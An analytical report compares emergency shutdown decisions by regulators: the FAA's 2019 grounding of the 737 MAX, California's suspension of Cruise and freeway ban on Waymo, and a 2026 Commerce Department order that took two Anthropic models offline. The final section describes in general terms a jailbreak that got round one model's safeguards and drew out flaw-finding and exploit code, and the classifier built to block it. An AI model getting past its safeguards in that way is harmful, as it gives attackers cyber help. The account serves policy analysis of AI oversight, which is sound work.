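On Wednesday morning Canada closed its airspace to the 737 MAX, citing satellite tracking data. Boeing also arranged an urgent call with Bahrami. Its staff overlaid the two aircraft's flight paths on a screen and pointed out how similar they were. They also reported that investigators at the crash site had found part of the flap mechanism in the retracted position, which mattered because MCAS operates only when the flaps are up. Bahrami told the committee that he left the call, walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet."

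President Trump announced the grounding to reporters at the White House that afternoon, and the FAA published its own statement at 3 p.m. Elwell's order, printed in the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), took effect at once. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), sent a week later, reported 74 American aircraft among the 387 worldwide.

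The FAA based its order on "some similarities" between the accidents and the "possibility of a shared cause" that needed investigation. Elwell did not find that MCAS had caused the second crash. A regulator could have reached something close to this modest finding on Sunday, because both crashes involved a new type of aircraft that went down minutes after take-off, and the FAA knew that the type had an unrepaired fault that could cause such a crash. Wednesday's evidence made the link much stronger, but the order did not require a link that strong.

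### What the inspector general found

The Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed these decisions in April 2023. Engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation because they saw similarities between the crashes. One had estimated the risk at more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An FAA official said the analysis suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to AP (2023). The engineer never finished the document, and managers did not review it because they lacked detailed flight data.

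AP reported that top officials had overruled the engineers, and Wallace gave a similar account in CNN's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*. AVweb disputed this in *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, saying that the agency had delayed while it interpreted data and had not overridden an internal recommendation. The inspector general's findings support part of each version. Individual engineers did recommend a grounding, and their superiors did not follow the advice, but officials in the Seattle office as well as at headquarters chose to wait.

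The officials had some reason to hesitate. The data that arrived on Monday were too rough to compare with the detailed records from Lion Air. AVweb also quotes the inspector general's finding that early information about the aircraft's configuration suggested that the crash "might not be related to MCAS". That information probably concerned the flaps, since evidence about them changed the officials' view on Wednesday. If the flaps had been extended, MCAS could not have been active, and the repair Boeing was preparing would not have addressed the cause of the crash.

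A short wait could therefore change the decision, and it added little risk. If the 25% estimate was right and covered all 387 aircraft, the chance that one of the 74 American aircraft would crash during the three days was about one in 360. If the estimate covered only the American aircraft, the chance was about one in 70. These risks are high by the standards of airline safety, but far smaller than the risk the FAA accepted by leaving the fault in place for months.

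The case for waiting is weaker because the FAA could have grounded the aircraft while it studied the satellite tracks and the wreckage. If the evidence had pointed away from MCAS, the agency could have lifted the order within days. The FAA described the grounding as temporary when it finally ordered one.

The inspector general concluded that the decision fitted the FAA's usual practice of waiting for detailed data. But the process was out of date, and the agency did not train its engineers uniformly to use it. It had not revised the underlying guidance in more than ten years and had little measured data on how pilots react to unexpected failures, HSToday reported. The FAA accepted all seven of the inspector general's recommendations, including that it document how it reaches urgent decisions such as a grounding.

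### Whether money explains the delay

The 737 MAX was Boeing's best-selling aircraft, and the United States grounded it for 20 months, until 18 November 2020. By December 2019 Boeing had about 400 finished aircraft in storage, and it stopped production from January to May 2020. In January 2020 it estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. Nobody at the FAA could have known in March 2019, when Boeing expected to finish the software in April, that the grounding would last so long or cost so much, but even a few weeks would have been expensive.

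Boeing also had access to the White House. According to press reports at the time, its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called Trump on 12 March and argued that the aircraft was safe. The same day, Elwell announced that there was no basis for a grounding. The timing is suspicious, but no published evidence shows that the White House passed the argument on to the FAA or asked it to wait. The agency had already taken the same position the day before the call, and if the call delayed the grounding at all, it did so by about a day.

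The FAA's explanation that it was waiting for data fits the events of March better. The inspector general read officials' emails from 10 to 13 March and found that they supported this explanation. Emails may leave out what people said on the telephone, but the agency also acted within hours of receiving the evidence about the flaps. By Tuesday evening foreign regulators had grounded much of the worldwide fleet, so delaying a US grounding protected only a small part of Boeing's business. Boeing stood to gain mostly in reputation, because a statement of confidence from the FAA might have persuaded other countries to reverse their decisions.

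The 2018 decision is more troubling. The House Transportation Committee attributed the FAA's failures to "regulatory capture", meaning the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. Bahrami had spent four years at a trade association that represents Boeing before returning to the FAA in 2017. He did not remember discussing the MAX with Boeing between the crashes, but emails show that in January 2019 a Boeing vice president asked for a call about Lion Air and that the two scheduled one. The committee could not establish whether the call took place. This does not show that Bahrami traded safety for Boeing's profits, and the committee's account of those months quotes no FAA official weighing the cost of a grounding.

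A separate inquiry by the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after the grounding, during the effort to return the aircraft to service, so they cannot explain why the grounding came late. But the finding suggests that FAA staff could be too receptive to Boeing about pilot reactions, on which the 2018 estimate depended. The committee also found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed an inspector general's review of the crashes. Given that finding and the agency's refusal to release its messages about the December assessment, the absence of any recorded discussion of cost is weaker evidence that the FAA did not consider it.

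Boeing's commercial interests had certainly influenced what the FAA and pilots knew. One of Boeing's main goals for the MAX was to spare airlines the expense of simulator training. Captain Daniel Carey, who led the American Airlines pilots' union, testified that this was why Boeing made the aircraft feel like earlier 737s and added MCAS. Boeing then kept MCAS out of the manuals and did not disclose its test pilot's failure. FAA officials who sincerely believed that pilots could cope were therefore relying on information shaped partly by those commercial interests. This economic pressure is less direct than a telephone call to the president, and an agency can yield to it without discussing what a grounding would cost.

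### The MAX since 2019

The FAA acted much faster after 5 January 2024, when a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, killing nobody. The agency grounded 171 aircraft the next day, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). It acted after a single accident and before investigators had established who had left the panel loose.

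Grounding the MAX 9 in January 2024 was an easier decision than the one in 2019. The hole in the aircraft was visible, and airlines could inspect the same panel on every other MAX 9. The FAA at first expected each inspection to take four to eight hours, so it had reason to think the grounding would be short. But it kept the aircraft on the ground while it worked out a more thorough inspection, which it approved on 24 January. It also refused to let Boeing increase production of any MAX model (FAA, 2024), which suggests that it was willing to cost Boeing money.

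The FAA has been slower with a hazard in the aircraft's engines. When a bird strike breaks a fan blade, a safety feature called the load reduction device protects the engine from further damage, but it can also release oil into the hot part of the engine, which sends smoke into the aircraft. This happened twice in 2023, on flights from Havana in March and New Orleans in December, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Faces Another 737 MAX Audit*. On the New Orleans flight, smoke filled the cockpit within seconds and the pilots struggled to see their instruments, but they landed safely with 139 people on board.

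FAA offices disagreed about whether to require temporary changes while Boeing and the engine's manufacturer prepared a permanent fix. FODNews reported that in November 2024 the agency's Corrective Action Review Board decided to rely on a software fix without ordering interim procedures. Airlines are not expected to have the software on every aircraft before mid-2028, more than five years after the first incident.

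The Transportation Department's inspector general examined that choice in April 2026. *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events* found that the agency had followed its policy but needed to assess the hazard further. This finding closely resembles the 2023 verdict on the grounding. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reported that the auditors wanted the FAA to do more about the risk.

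As it did after the Lion Air crash, the FAA has left aircraft with a known hazard in service and is relying on pilots until new software arrives. The danger may well be smaller this time, since it requires a damaging bird strike and both crews landed safely. That could justify leaving the aircraft in service, but it is a poor reason to reject interim precautions, which cost far less than a grounding. The long wait also exposes many more flights to the hazard. FODNews estimates that about 800 aircraft with these engines now fly in the United States. That is nearly 11 times as many as the FAA grounded in March 2019, and stopping them would disrupt air travel far more than the 2019 order did.

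## Driverless cars in California: the Cruise suspension and the Waymo freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can halt a driverless car service immediately, and since April 2026 it has had a general power to halt only part of one. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In November 2026, six days after three cars operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, entered a construction zone, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo's city service kept running.

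### The power to suspend or restrict a permit

A company needs a deployment permit from the DMV to run a driverless service and a separate permit to test cars without a driver. In 2023 the DMV normally had to give 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit, but the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* listed six grounds on which it could suspend one immediately. Two of these were that the company had misrepresented safety information and that the DMV had determined, based on the cars' performance, that they were not safe for the public.

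The DMV "may" act on those grounds but didn't have to, as with the NRC's and FAA's powers. Under the stricter testing rule (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.42*), the DMV normally gave 15 days' notice but "shall immediately suspend" a permit if safety on public roads required it. An official convinced of the danger therefore had a duty to act, although the DMV still decided for itself whether immediate suspension was necessary.

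The DMV replaced these rules in April 2026. It can now act immediately against an "imminent hazard", which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a condition with a substantial likelihood of causing or worsening a severe injury unless the department steps in before it can finish investigating. Officials applying this definition will have to act on incomplete evidence, which the managers at Davis-Besse and the FAA were reluctant to do. But the new ground for immediate action is narrower than the old one, because the DMV must now give 30 days' notice when a risk is merely "unreasonable".

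The larger change is that the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets the department issue partial orders, which can cut the number of cars, keep them off certain roads, shorten their hours or require a human on board. A company that receives an immediate order has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or an employee the director appoints conducts the hearing.

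None of the grounds for immediate action mentions cost, but the DMV has some interest in the industry's success. In the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), its director said the rules "support the growth of the AV industry."

### Cruise, October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an unidentified vehicle hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before stopping again. California DMV (2023) gave this account in the order suspending Cruise's driverless testing permit.

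Cruise met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day and showed them video from the car's cameras. According to the order, the footage ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest of the video, and received it on 13 October.

On 24 October the DMV indefinitely suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The company paused its driverless service in San Francisco, as ITS International's *Cruise 'pauses' driverless operations in San Francisco* (2023) reported.

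In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal regulators and agreed to pay $500,000. The next month General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension damaged the company, but it may not have been the main reason the business ended.

### Why the suspension took three weeks

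The missing footage explains part of the delay. On 3 October the DMV knew that another vehicle had started the crash and that the Cruise car had braked hard, which was a weak basis for shutting down the service. Officials had not seen the part of the video that showed the car making things worse. As in the case of FirstEnergy's false statements about its inspections, the regulator lacked the information most likely to lead to a shutdown order.

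The DMV took another 11 days to act after it received the full video, and Cruise was free to keep its driverless cars on the road during that time. Neither the order nor the public statement explains the delay. Drafting and legal review would have taken some of that time, but the order cites no test, expert report or other evidence that arrived after 13 October. In it, the DMV found only that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved, and that they should stop until it could decide whether they were safe. Officials could have reached that conclusion on the day they watched the video.

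No published document links the delay to money, and there was also organised pressure for tighter limits on driverless cars. San Francisco's government had asked a second state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, to make the cars meet safety requirements before allowing more of them, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The city attorney applauded the suspension. When a local government speaks for the people at risk, a regulator is less likely to hear mainly from the licensee.

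The DMV gave as reasons both the danger posed by the cars and Cruise's withholding of information. Either was enough to suspend the deployment permit immediately. Withholding information was also a ground for suspending the testing permit, but the DMV could skip the 15 days' notice only if safety required it. The DMV connected the two reasons by arguing that the missing information had kept the department from judging promptly whether the cars were safe.

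The two reasons are hard to separate because Cruise had left out the most dangerous part of the crash. If the company had shown everything on 3 October, the DMV might have suspended it sooner or accepted a promise to change the software. The omission made the DMV much less likely to accept such a promise, because a regulator that lets a company keep operating during a repair has to trust what the company says about the fault. By mid-October, the DMV had good reason not to trust Cruise.

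### Waymo, November 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into active construction zones, and Waymo paused its freeway service that month to update its software. It then recalled about 4,000 cars over 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, including some in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Waymo resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July, with California to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

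The repair did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

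The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, but the order did not become public until 17 November. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said in the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that the freeway service was an imminent hazard because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present. He told KQED in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the incidents of 18 May.

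Waymo answered that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and that its cars had hit nothing there, but it stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that this affected five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo kept carrying passengers on city streets and planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Before the ban ends, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. As of 18 November, the DMV had set no date for lifting the ban.

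The DMV acted within six days of the November incidents but almost six months after those in May. The wait after May is easier to defend than the FAA's decision to leave the 737 MAX flying after the Lion Air crash, because Waymo kept its passenger service off the freeways while it worked on the software. The weak point was that Waymo resumed freeway service without good enough evidence that its cars could recognise a closed freeway.

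### Whether the freeway ban was a false alarm

Waymo claims that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. According to Potter, the figure covers the miles its cars have driven with no human at the wheel. If the figure is right, Waymo's cars would have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers had 100. Suspending the whole service would then cause 82 extra injury crashes over that distance if every passenger travelled just as far with a human driver instead. Waymo's injury crash rate would have to rise more than fivefold to equal that of human drivers.

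Suspending a driverless fleet could easily lead to injuries if its cars are safer than human drivers, so regulators face more than the usual tradeoff between safety and money. Closing the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, by contrast, would have cost FirstEnergy money but was unlikely to injure anyone.

The 82% figure is much weaker evidence about the freeway ban. It is an average over miles that were probably mostly on city streets, since the public had used the freeway service for only about six months before the May pause. A fleet can have an excellent average and still be dangerous in one situation. Injury statistics also leave out near misses, such as a car driving through a work zone without hitting anybody.

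The lack of injuries on Route 101 is weak evidence of safety. If a car entering an active work zone had a one in five chance of hurting somebody, three cars would still get through without an injury about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). It matters more that cars were still entering closures after a recall meant to prevent it. The legal test is whether this service is likely to cause a severe injury if it continues, regardless of whether human drivers do worse.

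The freeway ban was therefore probably not a false alarm, though nobody has published an estimate of the risk. Suspending the entire service over the same incidents probably would have been a false alarm. The DMV could have considered a suspension almost that broad in the summer, because its rules allow it to suspend every car whose driving software is under an open federal recall.

### Restricting part of a service

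Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County around November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A full suspension would have cancelled all of these rides, about 33,000 a day. A freeway ban slows some trips and makes others impractical, but Waymo can still sell most of its rides.

Because a freeway ban costs less than a full suspension, it takes less danger to justify. Suppose a crash in a freeway work zone would do $100 million of harm, stopping Waymo's whole service until it fixed the problem would cost $50 million, and banning its cars only from freeways would cost $5 million. The full suspension is worth it if the chance of a crash is above 50%, and the freeway ban if it is above 5%. At a 10% chance, an official who could ban the cars from freeways should do so immediately, but would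 have a reason to wait if the only option were to stop the whole service.

A partial order works only if the danger is confined to the activity it stops. The freeway ban removed the risk of driving into a freeway work zone at high speed. Keeping Cruise off certain roads would have achieved much less, because the mistake its car made after hitting a pedestrian could have happened on almost any street. Requiring a human driver was more useful, and the 2023 suspension did this in effect by leaving in place only Cruise's permit for testing with a driver. Officials can also choose a partial measure because it is an easy compromise, as the NRC did when it accepted slightly cooler water at Davis-Besse while the cracked nozzles stayed in use.

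The DMV moved more quickly against Waymo than against Cruise, but this doesn't establish that the power to issue a partial order made it faster. Waymo's incidents were the latest in a known series, and a widely shared video showed one of them. In the Cruise case, the DMV first had to find out what had happened.

Driverless cars are also easier to regulate than reactors or aircraft in some respects. A crash in a work zone might kill several people, but it would not contaminate a region or kill a planeload of passengers, so a regulator can learn from small failures before a large one. Those failures happen on public roads, in front of police officers, construction crews and other drivers with cameras. The 2026 rules make use of these witnesses by letting the DMV demand information from a company based on a police notice or a credible public report. A regulator of frontier models, the most capable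 AI systems of their time, may have no such witnesses and depend on the developer for its evidence. The DMV needed another agency's help to learn that the Cruise car had moved again, even though this happened on a San Francisco street.

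## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department had acted about a day after a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. It withdrew the order on 30 June.

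### From launch to shutdown

The two products share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations for defending computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection.

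Amazon's researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. A White House official said the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof", according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*.

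The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked the company to fix the fault or pull the model and it refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. Both accounts could be true if officials pressed for a withdrawal but withheld most of their evidence. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

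Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by News Times (2026). That included foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement had no end date, and violating it carried criminal and civil penalties, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

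The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the models went offline for everyone. By contrast, California's freeway ban on Waymo stayed partial because the company could keep its cars off freeways.

### The negotiations and the withdrawal

Freifeld reported for Reuters that senior Anthropic technical staff were due at the Commerce Department the following Monday. On 18 June Representative Sam Liccardo and three House colleagues from both parties sent Lutnick a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what standard the department had applied, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order. They wanted answers by 26 June.

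On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The list had about 100 organisations, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but it was unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

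Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models. The law firm Spencer Fane, which had represented a customer suing over the order, described the terms in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

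Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. It worked in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised to give government testers more access to its most powerful models before release.

### An export rule used as a shutdown power

The NRC and the FAA issue emergency orders under laws written for reactors and aircraft, but Lutnick used export-control law, which can require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. He used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. These letters take effect without public consultation. Before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic had needed no licence to offer its models to foreigners. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to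 restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examined the letter's two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation for cases where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But nobody had ever used that regulation to restrict all foreigners worldwide. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the letter also didn't explain which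 military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Lawyers doubted even more that using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce had treated remote use of software as outside export law in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under that law, which suggests its members thought the law did not already cover it.

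Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic had complained about. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled programs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

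Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and called the legal framework "facially plausible". For example, a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for developing a cyberattack tool. This argument would more easily justify restricting certain answers than banning the whole model.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter "so badly drafted" that it might not cover chatbot access at all, Gizmodo reported. If it didn't, the law did not require Anthropic to shut off its users, but a company facing criminal penalties would be unwise to leave the models on to find out. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export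 Controls in Law360*. As a result, no court has ruled on whether the order was lawful.

The procedure also had far fewer safeguards than the NRC's, which includes stated reasons and a prompt chance to challenge the order. The letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the threat. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications require. Commerce can therefore act quickly in an emergency, but fewer people can catch a mistake before the order goes out. Without published criteria, other developers also cannot tell what would bring them a similar letter.

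### How dangerous the fault was

The government feared that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to break into computer systems. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

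Anthropic disputed the danger the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak. In Anthropic's later tests, three less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. The 12 June statement did not mention that code, so it made Amazon's findings sound milder than they were.

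Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Many of them may have wanted the tool back for their own work, but the government has not published a technical reply to them.

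The comparison with other models matters because a shutdown prevents an attack only if the attacker cannot get the same help elsewhere. If attackers could get it from models that stayed online, then *p*, the chance of harm that a shutdown would prevent, was close to zero for this fault, however alarming it looked.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. The official was referring to everything the underlying model could do, while Anthropic was describing the small part that the jailbreak had exposed. The government's position makes most sense if officials thought that one gap in the safeguards made a larger one likely. At the launch, Anthropic had said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But that risk already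 existed when the government allowed the launch, so Amazon's report justified a change of course only to the extent that it showed the risk was greater or nearer than officials had assumed.

The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since that model's vetted users already had a version with fewer safeguards. Concern about foreign access is a better explanation, and Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that it was part of the reason. But the order was so broad that it hurt the government's own work, because the NSA was among the users affected.

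Anthropic's statement of 12 June supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a power to block a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Licensees often accept a power in general but oppose its use against themselves, and Anthropic had a financial reason to call the finding minor. But its complaints about procedure hold however serious the jailbreak was.

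### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Critics suspected a political motive because the administration and Anthropic had been fighting since the winter. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", and Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Two days after the June order, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth posted that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out.

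Courts have disagreed about the earlier dispute. In August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The August ruling makes a retaliatory motive for the June order more plausible, but it concerned other decisions.

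Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, Tom's Hardware reported. Several facts support that denial. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and Commerce lifted the order within three weeks. The administration also restrained a competitor, OpenAI, which on 26 June limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. That request came before OpenAI's launch, however, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after it had launched its models.

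Bad relations may have affected the decision even if nobody meant to punish the company. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and would have avoided the order if it had fixed the fault or paused access. Officials who already distrusted Amodei could easily have mistaken a technical disagreement for a refusal to cooperate. California's regulators also had little reason to rely on Cruise's promises after it withheld video, but nobody has shown that Anthropic concealed anything comparable from the government.

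Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quoted, blamed the company's publicity, arguing that a firm that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually. Girnus had a point about why officials were ready to believe the warning, since Anthropic had spent months saying publicly how dangerous this class of model was.

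### Whether money made a difference

The order came 11 days after Anthropic filed draft papers for a share offering, which it announced on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter came from Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon, which gave the warning, therefore stood to lose money if the government overreacted.

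Economic pressure therefore neither prevented the order nor noticeably delayed it. This is weaker evidence of official courage than it looks, because most of the direct cost fell on a company that several senior officials disliked, while its American competitors went on selling their models. Lutnick bore little of *C*, so a false alarm would have done little harm to the people who ordered it. An order against a company the White House favoured, or against every large developer at once, would be a much harder test of that courage.

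Money may have affected how long the order lasted. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that both sides wanted a quick settlement, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The new classifier explains the withdrawal equally well, and no published document shows which mattered more. The main risk for investors was a long dispute. The forecasting company FutureSearch hardly changed its median date for the share offering, but cut its estimate of the chance that it would happen by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar action could recur, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

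### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The strongest public evidence that the order was a false alarm comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's full assessment would be better evidence than Anthropic's two-line account of it, because strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

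Whether the order was justified also depends partly on when the government did its own testing. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. If CAISI or the NSA had compared Fable 5 with older models before Friday afternoon and found that the jailbreak gave attackers something new, the order was probably a justified precaution. If nobody made that comparison until later, officials acted on Amazon's report and a quick second opinion.

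Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, so it should have been able to check whether anyone had exploited the fault between 9 and 12 June. Evidence of misuse would support the government, but a lack of it would prove little because the model had been public for only three days.

The new classifier is ambiguous evidence. It shows that Anthropic could improve its safeguards, which supports the government's argument that the company should have done so when first asked. But companies also fix minor faults under pressure, and Anthropic maintains that this fault exposed only routine defensive work.

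A short shutdown could have been reasonable even if the alarm proved false. Officials had a report of a possible flaw in the safeguards of an extremely capable model, and they could find out within days whether weaker models produced the same results. A closure of that length resembles the four-week test of the invented reactor, where stopping briefly was better than running the risk. The other two weeks are harder to justify unless the government found something in its tests that it has not disclosed.

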